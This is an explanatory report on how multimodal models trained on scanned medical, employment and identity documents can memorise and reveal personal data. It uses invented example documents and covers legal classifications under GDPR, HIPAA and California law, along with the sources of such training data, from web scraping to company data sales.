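# Privacy risks of personal data in scanned documents used to train multimodal models

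## How models learn from scanned documents

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and usually answers in text. Developers train many such models on document images (scans, photographs and rendered PDF pages). Some of these pages are medical letters, employment contracts, résumés or identity papers, and a model trained on them can later reveal details about the people they describe. Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on scanned business documents in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*. They blanked out the answer to a question on a page from the training set, then asked the model the question. The model sometimes still answered correctly, and some of those answers were personal details that occurred only once in the training data.

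This section uses two invented documents as examples. One is a hospital discharge letter for Joan Pellow, born 9 April 1957, with a diagnosis of epilepsy and a prescription for lamotrigine, 150 mg twice a day. The other is an employment contract in which Halden Freight Ltd hires Owen Tarrant as payroll manager at £48,250 a year. Both are scans, which a computer stores as grids of coloured dots, or pixels. The word "epilepsy" in the scanned letter is a patch of dark pixels.

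### Two ways to read a page

Older systems begin with optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts the text in an image into characters. *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models* (Dentan, Paran and Shabou, 2024) describes the usual pipeline. The OCR engine returns a list of words, each with a bounding box, the coordinates of the rectangle around the word. A tokeniser then cuts the words into tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, so a rare word such as "lamotrigine" may become several tokens. The model then works from the tokens and their boxes.

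LayoutLM, a Microsoft Research model, is the standard example. *LayoutLM* (Xu, Li et al., 2019) scales every page to a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 across and down, starting at the top left. On the Pellow letter, "Diagnosis:" might be at 80 across and 410 down, and "epilepsy" at 200 across and 410 down. The model combines a numerical code for each coordinate with the code for the token, so its input includes each word's position on the page. Position is informative because the value for a label like "Passport ID:" is usually to the right of the label or below it. The same convention links "epilepsy" to "Diagnosis:" in the Pellow letter.

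An OCR-free system works directly from the page image, without first extracting a list of words. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021) at the Korean company Naver built one called Donut, described in *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer*. Donut takes the page as an image of 2,560 by 1,920 pixels. A visual encoder cuts the image into small patches and converts them into vectors, and a text decoder produces the output from those vectors one token at a time. Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid the computation OCR requires, its inflexibility across languages, and the effect of its errors on later steps. If an OCR engine misreads a smudged "150 mg" as "750 mg", every later step uses the wrong dose.

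A text filter can search for Pellow's diagnosis in an OCR-based system, where it is a string of characters, but not in an OCR-free system, where it exists only as pixels. Many models take both text and images. Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOCMIA* that image encoders need a shrunken copy of the page, which can make the print unreadable, so developers also supply the OCR text. Deleting the diagnosis from the text given to these models still leaves it in the image.

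### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, usually in two stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a very large general collection of data, using a task that needs no hand-made labels. In fine-tuning, they train the same model further on a smaller set of examples of the job they want it to do.

LayoutLM's pre-training used more than 11 million scanned pages from the IIT-CDIP Test Collection, an archive that includes letters, memos and résumés. For the main task, the training procedure picked 15% of the tokens on a page, replaced most of them with a blank marker, kept their positions, and had the model predict the missing text. Suppose the Pellow letter had been in that archive and the procedure had blanked out "epilepsy". The model could infer the diagnosis from the surrounding text, where lamotrigine is a strong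 hint, or reproduce the word from an earlier pass over the same letter.

Donut was pre-trained to write out all the text on a page in reading order. Kim and colleagues used 11 million scans from the same archive, with target transcriptions from a commercial OCR product, so even this OCR-free model depended on OCR to learn to read. They added 2 million artificial pages with text from Wikipedia. Training ran for 200,000 steps of 196 pages each, which is about 39 million page views, or roughly three passes over the whole collection. This pre-training teaches the model to produce every legible word on a page like the discharge letter, including the name and the dose.

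Fine-tuning sets are far smaller and often come directly from a company's operations. For one test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Donut on 20,000 Japanese business cards from a live Naver service, with name, company and address among the eleven fields. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models*, used images of 16 kinds of certificate, including social security certificates, from a working platform for electronic tenders. An OCR pipeline trained on these documents scored 68.08% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing fields. A general model with 7 billion weights scored 86.43% without any training on the certificates, given suitable instructions and examples, and 93.65% after fine-tuning. For companies that process documents in bulk, that seven-point gain is a strong incentive to fine-tune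 even newer models on real documents. The fine-tuning labels also included a transcript of each full page, so the model was trained on all the text of a certificate and not only the fields the platform needed.

### Answering questions and filling in fields

Most research on what document models reveal uses two tasks. One is document question answering, often called DocVQA after the dataset that Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar introduced in *DocVQA* (2020). The model receives a page image and a written question and must produce the answer. Given the discharge letter and "What medication was prescribed?", it should output "lamotrigine". The questions in that dataset are purely extractive, meaning the answer always appears on the page, so the task requires reading but no outside knowledge.

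In key information extraction, the model fills in a fixed list of fields. For the contract, these could be employee, employer, job title and salary. *Beyond Visual Evidence* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses family name, given name, date of birth, document number and place of birth for identity cards and passports.

The two kinds of system fill the fields differently. LayoutLM tags each word without writing it out, marking "Owen" as the beginning of a name and "Tarrant" as the end. Dentan and colleagues say that training data is hard to recover from such models partly because they cannot generate fluent text. Donut generates the name itself, between markers that open and close the field, and simple software converts the sequence into a structured record.

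A generative model can treat extraction as a series of questions ("What is the annual salary?"), and Nguyen and colleagues describe question answering as a common format for both tasks. The difference still matters for privacy, because the answer to each question is a single value, while a model trained to fill in whole records learns to output Tarrant's name and salary together. Revealing a salary with a name attached does more harm than revealing the number alone.

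### The training objective

For document question answering, fine-tuning comes down to one instruction:

minimise −log p(answer | image, question)

Training aims to minimise the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer given the page image and the question. The loss is 3.91 when p is 0.02, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 0.05 when p is 0.95. For an answer of several tokens, p is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed given the correct earlier tokens, so the loss is the sum of the losses for each token. After each batch of examples, the training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

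Suppose a model is trained to answer "What is the diagnosis?" for the Pellow letter, and it initially gives the correct answer, "epilepsy", a probability of 0.02. Some changes to the weights make the model better at finding the label "Diagnosis:" and reading the text beside it, which also helps with every other discharge letter. Other changes tie "epilepsy" to features peculiar to this page, such as the name Joan Pellow, the letterhead or a crooked stamp. These changes help only with this letter, and they still lead the model towards "epilepsy" when someone covers the diagnosis with a white box.

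The model can bring the probability to 0.95 and the loss to 0.05 either by reading the answer on the page or by remembering it. The loss formula does not distinguish between the two, because it contains only the probability of the answer. In practice the weights probably come to hold some of both. Training favours reading, because an improvement in reading lowers the loss on thousands of pages at once. Memory matters more where the text is hard to read. If the letter is a poor fax and "epilepsy" is a grey smear at the resolution used for training, the loss on that example can fall only through a lucky guess from context or through memory.

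Pinto and colleagues trained Donut on the same questions at four image resolutions and hand-checked 4,654 hidden answers. They attributed 63 of these to memorisation at the highest resolution, then 109, 168 and 756 as the resolution dropped. Their intuition is that blurred text is harder to read, which makes memorising the easier way to lower the loss. Ordinary overtraining is an unlikely cause, since they stopped each run according to its performance on pages outside the training set.

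The same competition occurs after training, when a user submits a page with little readable text. Xu, Wang and colleagues found that their identity-document models, given images without any usable text, still filled in the fields and often produced a real combination of name and document number from the training set. In *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of current systems, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that models which generate text from page images may rely on learned patterns when the visual evidence is poor, and then invent text or phantom table rows. Such text does not necessarily describe a real person.

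### One letter, many training examples

The objective applies to a page, a question and an answer together, so one page can supply many training examples. Four questions about the discharge letter, on the name, date of birth, diagnosis and drug, make four examples with the same image. Training normally runs over the whole set several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Xu, Wang and colleagues trained for 15 epochs on 5,000 identity documents. At that rate, the model would process the Pellow letter 60 times, 15 for each of its four questions. Small sets tend to get more passes. LayoutLM, for example, was fine-tuned on form understanding for 100 epochs with 149 forms.

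Four questions per page is realistic. *Document Visual Question Answering Challenge 2020* (Mathew, Tito and colleagues, 2020) reports 50,000 questions over 12,767 page images, or close to four per page. Docmatix, a much larger dataset made from PDFs, has about the same density, with 9.5 million question-answer pairs on 2.4 million page images according to *LFRAG* (2026). Its documents have up to four pages and average between seven and eight pairs each. Docmatix's developers explain in *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) that a language model wrote the questions from each page's OCR text. With no human annotators to pay, little limits the number of questions per document.

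How often the same image recurs in training depends on how developers pack the data. The collection used to train the Idefics models, which includes Docmatix, joins all the question-answer pairs about one image into a single conversation, so the page appears once per epoch, though each answer still adds to the loss. The answers also follow one another in the same text, so the model trains on "Joan Pellow" as the answer to one question and then on "epilepsy" as the answer to the next.

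Nguyen and colleagues argue that this repeated exposure makes a model more likely to memorise specific details of a document. The usual check for duplicates would also miss the repetition, because a search for identical files in the training folder would find only one copy of the discharge letter.

### What current general models do with a page

In October 2023, Dentan and colleagues described OCR-free systems as rarely deployed. By late 2026, general-purpose models such as GPT-6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 could read page images as one of their many abilities. In a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues, the best general-purpose model scores 93.70 on OmniDocBench, a benchmark for converting whole pages into structured text. The specialised and hybrid document systems score between 93.26 and 96.91.

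Commercial services now largely combine the two kinds of system. Anthropic's *PDF support* page states that the system converts each page of a submitted PDF into an image and supplies the extracted text with it. OpenAI's *File inputs* guide describes the same arrangement for models with vision. Google's *Document understanding* guide states that Gemini 3 models receive the page images together with any text embedded in the file. What Gemini receives therefore depends on how the file was made. If Halden Freight exported Tarrant's contract from a word processor, Gemini receives the salary as both text and pixels. A plain scan of the same contract has no embedded text, so Gemini receives only the pixels.

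These guides cover the files that customers send in, not the files that developers train on. Li, Ma and colleagues describe four stages in training general models. Developers first connect a vision component to a language model, then pre-train the two together on mixed images and text, then fine-tune on instructions, and in many cases finish with training on preferences or on automatically checked answers. Developers generally do not disclose what share of the training mixture is documents. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives more detail than most. For document parsing alone, it lists 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, drawn equally from ten document types, and another 4 million documents that it describes only as internal.

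## What makes a diagnosis or a salary in a document personal

A diagnosis in a document is personal when the document also identifies the patient, as when a discharge letter has a patient's name and date of birth on the same page as a diagnosis of epilepsy. In a collection of millions of PDFs, the word "epilepsy" also appears in textbooks, drug leaflets and research papers, but a model that learns the word from those pages learns nothing about any patient.

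An identifier, such as a name or passport number, points to a person. An indirect identifier, such as a clinic, visit date or job title, fits many people but can single one out when combined with other details or with what a reader already knows. For example, many people were born on 9 April 1957, but few of them attended the same clinic. A sensitive attribute is a fact, such as a diagnosis, medication or salary, that can harm the person it describes if it is disclosed.

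Harm usually comes from the link between an identifier and a sensitive attribute. An employer who learns that Pellow has epilepsy may decide not to hire her, but neither her name nor the word "epilepsy" reveals that on its own. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, apply this idea in their tests of a text model trained on clinical notes. In their view, the risk depends on whether the model repeats its training text, the type of information involved, and whether anyone can tie that information to a specific person. A model might reproduce a long passage word for word without causing harm if the passage is template wording, such as "Negative for chest pain", that recurs in many patients' notes.

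A home address alone can endanger someone in hiding, and a name with a passport number may be enough for fraud.

### How the law classes each field

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has the broadest definition. Article 4(1), which the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is personal data?* reproduces in full, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identified directly or indirectly, through details such as a name, an identification number, location data or factors specific to their physical, economic or social identity. Every field in the two invented documents meets this definition. Both documents look British, and the United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definitions in its own law when it left the EU.

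Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special category data. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, lists the categories as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Pellow's epilepsy is special category data because it concerns health. Tarrant's salary of £48,250 falls outside these categories, so the special prohibition on processing does not apply to it, but it is still personal data and the GDPR's general rules apply in full. A payslip can reveal special category data that a contract may not, since a deduction for union dues reveals union membership and a line of sick pay reveals something about health.

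HIPAA, the US health privacy law, depends much more on who holds the information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) builds up the term protected health information (PHI) in two steps. Individually identifiable health information must:

- come from or reach a health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse (a firm that converts health data between formats);
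- relate to a person's health, care or payment for care; and
- identify the person, or give a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so.

PHI is information of this kind in any form or medium, with a few exclusions, so a scan of the Pellow letter counts as much as the paper original. According to the US health department's page *If my employer requires proof of my COVID-19 vaccination status*, HIPAA applies only to providers, health plans and clearinghouses and, to some extent, to their business associates, the contractors that handle health information for them. A company that digitises letters for the hospital would normally be a business associate. An AI developer that finds a copy of the same letter on the web normally would not, even though both copies show the same diagnosis.

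California's privacy act covers larger businesses and those that trade in personal data. *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (California Legislature, 2024) defines personal information as anything that identifies a consumer or household or could reasonably be linked to them, directly or indirectly. Its examples include employment-related information, which covers Tarrant's salary, and it expressly includes paper documents and image files. The state privacy agency's regulations (CPPA, 2026) list health information and passport numbers as sensitive personal information, but not pay. The EU's special categories of data include health but neither passport numbers nor pay.

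The California act covers information "collected and analyzed" concerning a consumer's health, so a developer might argue that the wording excludes a page it collected along with millions of others but never analysed. The act also exempts PHI held by the bodies that HIPAA regulates, so it matters for the Pellow letter mainly when a copy reaches some other business.

The table below classifies the fields. Its HIPAA column applies if the hospital holds the letter, and its last column applies if an ordinary business covered by the California act holds copies of both documents.

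| Field | Role | GDPR | HIPAA | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Pellow, born 9 April 1957 | Identifiers | Personal data | PHI | Personal information |
| Epilepsy | Sensitive attribute | Special category data | PHI | Sensitive personal information |
| Lamotrigine, 150 mg twice a day | Sensitive attribute | Special category data | PHI | Sensitive personal information |
| Owen Tarrant | Identifier | Personal data | Outside | Personal information |
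| Payroll manager, Halden Freight Ltd | Indirect identifiers | Personal data | Outside | Personal information |
| £48,250 a year | Sensitive attribute | Personal data, not special category | Outside | Personal information, not sensitive |

### Missing names and telling details

Suppose someone blacks out Pellow's name and date of birth but leaves the name of the epilepsy clinic and the date of her visit. The clinic may have seen thirty patients that day. Its receptionist could find her in the appointment book, and a neighbour who drove her there could recognise her from the clinic and date alone. Ronaghi and colleagues list several kinds of people who might know a patient's appointment details, including billing staff, household members, other patients at the practice and anyone who can open a reminder email.

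The blacked-out letter is plainly still personal data for the clinic, but its status is less clear for an AI developer without the clinic's appointment book. Recital 26 of the GDPR refers to the means that the holder "or another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, which favours a broad reading. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow the definition, so that information would not be personal data for a company that has no realistic way to identify the person, even if someone else has one. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The outcome depends on their negotiations with the European Parliament. In the United States, HIPAA's de-identification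 standard includes visit dates among the details to remove.

A drug can disclose a diagnosis that the page never mentions. Biktarvy treats HIV, so "Biktarvy, once daily" next to a name is as revealing as the diagnosis. Truvada is less conclusive, because people without HIV also take it to avoid infection. Doctors prescribe lamotrigine for both epilepsy and bipolar disorder, so a reader who guesses wrong may harm the patient in a different way, by attributing to them a condition they don't have. To account for such disclosures, Ronaghi and colleagues removed drugs associated with a diagnosis from their prompts before testing whether the model would disclose that diagnosis.

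The GDPR defines health data broadly, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Data Concerning Health (Article 4(15) GDPR)* explains, and covers past, current and future health. A prescription for Truvada reveals something about a person's medical care whether or not the person has HIV. Under HIPAA, no inference is needed, since the definition of health care includes dispensing a prescribed drug. The ambiguity therefore matters less in law than in practice, where software that deletes the names of diseases from a page will leave the name of the drug.

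A job title can likewise reveal whose salary a document shows. Even with Tarrant's name crossed out, the contract still shows what Halden Freight pays its payroll manager. If the firm has only one, his colleagues know whose salary it is, and a stranger could probably find out from a professional networking site. The figure is then personal data because he can be identified indirectly. A salary of £31,000 for one unnamed driver out of forty can't be linked to a particular person, unless all forty drivers earn the same, in which case it reveals what each of them earns.

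### A sick note in the wrong file

When a hospital employs one of its own patients, HIPAA's protection of her diagnosis depends on the role in which the hospital holds the record. Suppose Pellow is a nurse at the hospital that treated her. Her discharge letter, in the patient records, and a sick note, in her personnel file, both mention epilepsy. Only the letter is PHI, because the definition excludes "employment records held by a covered entity in its role as employer", and the hospital is a covered entity, meaning that HIPAA regulates it directly. HHS's *Employers and Health Information in the Workplace* confirms that the privacy rule protects a worker's patient records but not her employment records, even health-related ones.

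HIPAA does not cover a sick note that Tarrant gives to Halden Freight, even without the exclusion, because a freight company is not a covered entity. In most cases, his doctor still needs his authorisation before giving the company information directly. Other US laws may protect the note once the company has it, and Workplace Fairness' *Medical Privacy* cites the Americans with Disabilities Act and state law. Even so, a company that gives its scanned personnel files to a developer could pass on diagnoses without HIPAA governing the transfer. Under the GDPR, the note is health data in either file, and California's definition of sensitive personal information has no exception for personnel records.

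### Other people on the page

Suppose Tarrant's résumé names his former manager, Miriam Voss, as a referee, gives her mobile number, and mentions his daughter, born on 3 May 2019. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, a study of a large image-text dataset from the web, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the data subject, whom the information is about, from the uploader, who puts it online. Tarrant uploaded all of it, but Voss and his daughter are data subjects too. The number is Voss's personal data, and she may not know that he posted it. If she has written a reference that mentions his absences, it is information about him and, because it records her opinion, probably about her as well.

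The daughter is identifiable through her father even if the résumé omits her name. In the EU her birth date is ordinary personal data. In California it is sensitive if the business actually knows that she is under 16, and a business that wilfully disregards a child's age counts as knowing it. Anyone who reads the page can work out her age, but it is much less clear that a company "knows" it if none of its staff has opened the page.

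### Contextual integrity and information that is already public

The legal definitions sort information mostly by its kind and its holder. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different approach, contextual integrity, under which a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Pellow's neurologist can send her diagnosis to her family doctor in confidence, as any patient would expect, but sending the same letter to her employer would be a breach. Likewise, sending Tarrant's salary to the tax office, or to a mortgage lender at his request, does not wrong him.

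When a developer trains a model on the letter, the diagnosis reaches the developer and potentially anyone who can query the model, but the duty of confidence does not carry over to them. Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scraping cannot respect contextual integrity. One of their examples is a picture from a news article about a high school student at a queer event. The student gave the interview and photo to the news site, probably for that article alone, but the picture and a caption with the student's name ended up in an AI training dataset. California's regulations similarly require a business's purposes to match the consumer's reasonable expectations or be compatible with the context in which it collected the information.

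Developers who train on web pages can answer that the information was already public. If anyone with a search engine can find Pellow's letter, a model that has learned it seems to add little. They can also say that the fault lies with whoever posted it. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to images on the web, and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the dataset did not host the images. California law accepts a version of the argument, because its act does not apply to "publicly available" information, even sensitive facts such as a diagnosis.

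A page can be on the web without the person having made it public, as with the patient's records in the LAION-5B case. California's exclusion requires a reasonable basis to believe that the information is lawfully available from the consumer or from widely distributed media, and it is hard to see what basis a company has for a page it has never examined. But the exclusion also covers information made available by someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, if the consumer did not restrict it to a specific audience. Voss gave Tarrant her number, perhaps without saying who else could have it, so his résumé could make it "publicly available". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) would have deleted that clause, but a committee held the bill back in August 2026. The GDPR has no general exclusion for public information. Its ban on processing health data has several exceptions, such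 as explicit consent and medical care, but the one that concerns publicity applies only where the person has "manifestly made public" the data, so it does not cover leaked records.

Publication can also be reversed in a way that training cannot. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample of their dataset in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, and 19.0% of those failures (about 4% of all the links) occurred because access was not permitted. Some of those sites may only have been blocking automated downloads, but others may have withdrawn images that earlier users of the dataset had already copied.

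The argument from publicity is sound for some information. A listed company prints its chief executive's pay in the annual report so that anyone can read and repeat it, and contextual integrity also permits this because the information was meant to circulate widely. The theory is weaker where norms are still forming. If everyone comes to assume that developers scrape every résumé posted online, a test based on expectations gives the people who post them less protection. In later work, Nissenbaum addresses this problem by judging a new flow of information against the purposes of the setting as well as its habits. A hospital needs patients to be frank with their doctors, and Pellow has less reason to mention her seizures if the letter about them may end up in a training set, even if that has become common.

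## How medical, employment and identity documents enter training data

Joan Pellow's discharge letter could reach an AI developer without anyone selecting it for training. A crawler might copy it from a badly secured website, the hospital might train a model on its own files, or Pellow might upload a photograph of it to a chatbot to ask what lamotrigine does. If Halden Freight went bankrupt, an AI company could buy its records and get Owen Tarrant's contract with them. Anyone can download and search a public dataset, but evidence about private files comes mostly from court filings, news reports and the few developers who describe their data.

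### Web scraping

The most detailed evidence is the June 2025 audit of DataComp CommonPool, the web dataset that Hong and colleagues used in their arguments about scraping. CommonPool pairs 12.8 billion images with captions. Its creators took the image addresses and captions from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. They released a table of addresses rather than the images, so each user runs a script to download the images. By default, the script blurs faces, though imperfectly, and it does not blur printed text.

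By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. CommonPool's creators intended it for research and warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, but its licence allows commercial use. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows which of those models have used it. The creators designed it for models that match pictures with captions but cannot answer questions about a page. The audit is therefore direct evidence of what scraping collects, but only indirect evidence of what document-reading models have learned. It is relevant to those models because Common Crawl, CommonPool's source, also supplied the 3 million PDFs that Alibaba lists for Qwen3-VL.

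Hong and colleagues worked with a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million samples. They ran OCR on the images and searched the text for words such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". They then checked the hits by hand.

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| The text contains a résumé word and no obvious filler | 3,770 |
| The image downloads successfully | 3,634 |
| The image shows a legible résumé or cover letter, not clearly fake | 805 |
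| The document matches a real person with a public online presence | 168 |

The last step was to look for a LinkedIn profile or other public page with the same name and at least three other matching details, such as a job title, city or graduation year. The figure of more than 800 validated résumés in some news reports is the count before this check.

The sample is a thousandth of the dataset and contains 168 matched documents, so the estimate for the whole dataset is 168,000. The count would vary between random samples with a standard deviation of about √168, or 13. The published 95% range is 136,000 to 200,000, or 168 ± 32 in the sample. That is about 2.5 standard deviations each way instead of the usual two, because Hong and colleagues widened the range to allow for making several estimates from the same data.

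The true number of résumés is probably much higher, because many people have no public profile to match. Scaling up the 805 legible documents gives 805,000, although some may be convincing templates. The OCR software also missed text, finding 68% of the legible words in a test on 100 images from the dataset. A separate search of the captions found about 14,000 more samples, too many to check by hand.

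Most of the 168 documents gave contact details, and 112 included a postal address, 11 of which were explicitly home addresses. Some also gave a date of birth, a passport or driving licence number, a disability or a criminal record. Others contained details of relatives and referees, such as Tarrant's daughter and Miriam Voss in his résumé.

Three domains supplied 134 of the 168 images: 54 from bing.net, 53 from pinimg.com and 27 from slidesharecdn.com. These belong to a search engine, Pinterest and a site for sharing slides and documents, so many of the files were probably copies of pages that first appeared elsewhere. If Tarrant deleted his résumé from his own website, a copy on an image-hosting site could still end up in the next download.

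The audit shows that CommonPool includes identity documents, but not how many. It found passports from various countries, US driving licences, social security numbers, and credit cards with the holder's name and security code. Most of the birth certificates it found belonged to celebrities, and some US states publish such certificates anyway. One social security number appeared in a military document that an account in the person's own name had posted on social media. Another website had copied the image, and CommonPool linked to that copy.

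The evidence on health is thinner. Some résumés disclosed a disability, and one picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and condition. Hong and colleagues also ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags possible personal details in text, and it marked about 8,900 captions and 8,200 OCR texts in the sample as "Medical". Many of Presidio's detections were false, and even a correct one might be a drug leaflet rather than a patient's record, so multiplying these figures by 1,000 to get millions of medical images would be unreliable. Even in the résumé search, which used much more specific words, 78% of the downloaded images failed the first visual check.

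The best-known medical case involved photographs of an artist who goes by the name Lapine. In September 2022, Ars Technica reported that she had found pictures of her face in LAION-5B. Her doctor had taken them in 2013 for her medical file. He died in 2018, and she did not know how the pictures had got onto the web. Ars Technica's reporters then searched the dataset and found thousands of similar patient photographs. Developers used parts of LAION-5B, which overlaps substantially with CommonPool, to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

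### Public archives and PDF collections

The IIT-CDIP collection, which supplied the pre-training pages for LayoutLM and Donut, consists of tobacco companies' internal files. Lawsuits in the United States forced the companies to release them, and the University of California, San Francisco, put them online. DocVQA's pages come from the same university's Industry Documents Library, which also holds files from other industries. The people named in these letters and memos did not publish them, and many wrote them decades before anyone trained a model on scans.

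Personnel documents are a substantial part of the archive. RVL-CDIP, a subset widely used to test document classifiers, has 400,000 pages in 16 equal categories. One category contains 25,000 pages labelled as résumés, although some of the labels are wrong. Larson, Lim and Leach reported in 2023 that RVL-CDIP contains US social security numbers. A developer who wanted only clean, public-domain business paperwork would still get people's identifiers.

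Newer collections draw on PDFs from the web, and their privacy filters are narrow. FinePDFs, a text corpus that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl and released in 2025, masks email and IP addresses, which have regular formats that simple software can recognise. A filter of that kind would remove the hospital's email address from Pellow's letter but leave her name, date of birth and diagnosis. The email address would still be legible in the page image.

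### Files that companies sell and contractors upload

Developers training AI agents to do office work now want internal company files, because the public web has few complete records of how an office runs. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down, runs a service called Asset Hub that sells some of these records. According to Futurism's *Whale Fall*, failed companies can use it to sell Slack archives, emails and code, which SimpleClosure is supposed to anonymise first. This data may be the most valuable asset left at a company with debts and no remaining staff. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) puts the total at more than 150 deals by October 2026. One founder expected about $15,000 for the contents of his company's Google, Notion, Figma and Slack accounts.

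Buyers are interested in customer records as well as employee records. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train its Grok models.

The largest documented sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that closed in May 2026. Google won the auction in August with a $10 million bid. Bomey's *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that the hiring company Mercor had offered $7.5 million. The data included about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and human resources files. George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that the sale excluded 97.5 million passenger profiles but included more than 175,000 employee records.

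Spirit Airlines' agreement to sell data to Google covered payroll records, tax forms, time cards and other employee data going back to 1986, according to Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*. They work for EPIC, a privacy group that supported the flight attendants' union in court, but the union's own filing has a similar list. The union objected that the agreement protected nearly all categories of customer data and left most employee data exposed, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*.

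Google responded that a third party would remove all personally identifiable information before Google received anything. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the original agreement, Google would choose and pay that third party, and the cleaned data had to keep its "referential integrity", meaning that the links between records survive. If Tarrant had worked for Spirit and become "Employee 4417" in the payroll file, he would also be Employee 4417 in the emails and time cards. An agent can learn more about office work from linked records than from unlinked ones. But if the cleaning missed his signature at the bottom of one email, a reader could connect his name to his salary and everything else under that number.

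*Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a bankruptcy judge approved the sale under stricter final terms on 17 November, after the union had withdrawn its objection. Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. An assessor chosen jointly with the union will review the de-identified data. Smalley does not list payroll records or tax forms among the exclusions, so Google will presumably receive pay data without names. These protections followed a union's legal challenge and criticism from 121 federal lawmakers, help that the staff of a ten-person start-up are unlikely to have when its founder sells their messages.

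Contractors are a smaller source. WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data company, were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs as original files, such as Word documents and PDFs. The companies told contractors to delete confidential and personal information first, but individual contractors may not recognise that a job title or clinic date can identify someone. The people described in the files are not party to the arrangement and may never hear of it.

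### Documents that users upload to chatbots

Whether a chatbot provider can train on an uploaded letter depends mainly on the type of account. In 2025, OpenAI's terms let it train on what consumers submitted to ChatGPT, including files, unless they opted out. That August, Anthropic began asking consumers to choose whether it could train on their chats, and it extended storage to five years for those who agreed. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default. Providers can revise these terms, so the rules for a given letter depend on when the user uploaded it. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) points out that few rules directly govern how a chatbot may use private details to influence people, which makes the companies' own promises more important.

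The account also determines who controls whether a document may be used for training. If Pellow uploads her own letter, she can change the training setting herself. But if a clerk at Halden Freight uploads Tarrant's contract to a personal account to get a summary of the notice period, the consumer terms apply, and the clerk's settings determine whether the provider may train on Tarrant's salary. If the clerk used the company's business account instead, the contract would normally stay out of training.

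A user's message can also reveal information that is not in the uploaded document. Pellow might type "this is my letter, should I tell my employer?", which confirms that she is the patient and adds a fact the hospital never recorded. Providers do not publish how many medical or employment documents users upload, or how many of those pages end up in training data.

### Organisations that train on their own records

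Some organisations train models on personal documents because they need the models to read such documents. Naver's business cards and the certificates from the electronic tender platform entered training data this way. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example, in which a multimodal model with 3 billion weights was fine-tuned on about 130,000 scanned pages of Bangladeshi land registers. One version of the model writes out the owners' names, fathers' names and addresses.

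On villages outside the training set, the fine-tuned models were 95.0% accurate on index pages and 96.8% on full records. The best commercial model, Claude Opus 5.5 with worked examples, scored 78.7% and 81.2%. An office with handwritten files therefore has a practical reason to train models on them, even though general models can now read most printed pages.

Much of that gain came from a fraction of the records. The score was 93.0% with 6,000 index pages and 94.7% with 20,000. Adding another 21,000 pages raised it by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The full records, with their long handwritten entries on owners, benefited more from extra pages, gaining two points between 20,000 and 89,000 pages. An office that measured the score as it added pages could leave tens of thousands of index pages out of training with almost no loss in score.

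The registers are not allowed to leave government offices, so the finished system runs on a workstation inside the office. The model was also trained on each page only once, compared with 15 times in the identity-document experiment by Xu, Wang and colleagues. During the research, however, Munim and colleagues tested commercial services on samples of the registers, with the data owner's permission. They also gave 4,000 training pages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate explanations for the model to learn from, but the explanations did not improve the model's score.

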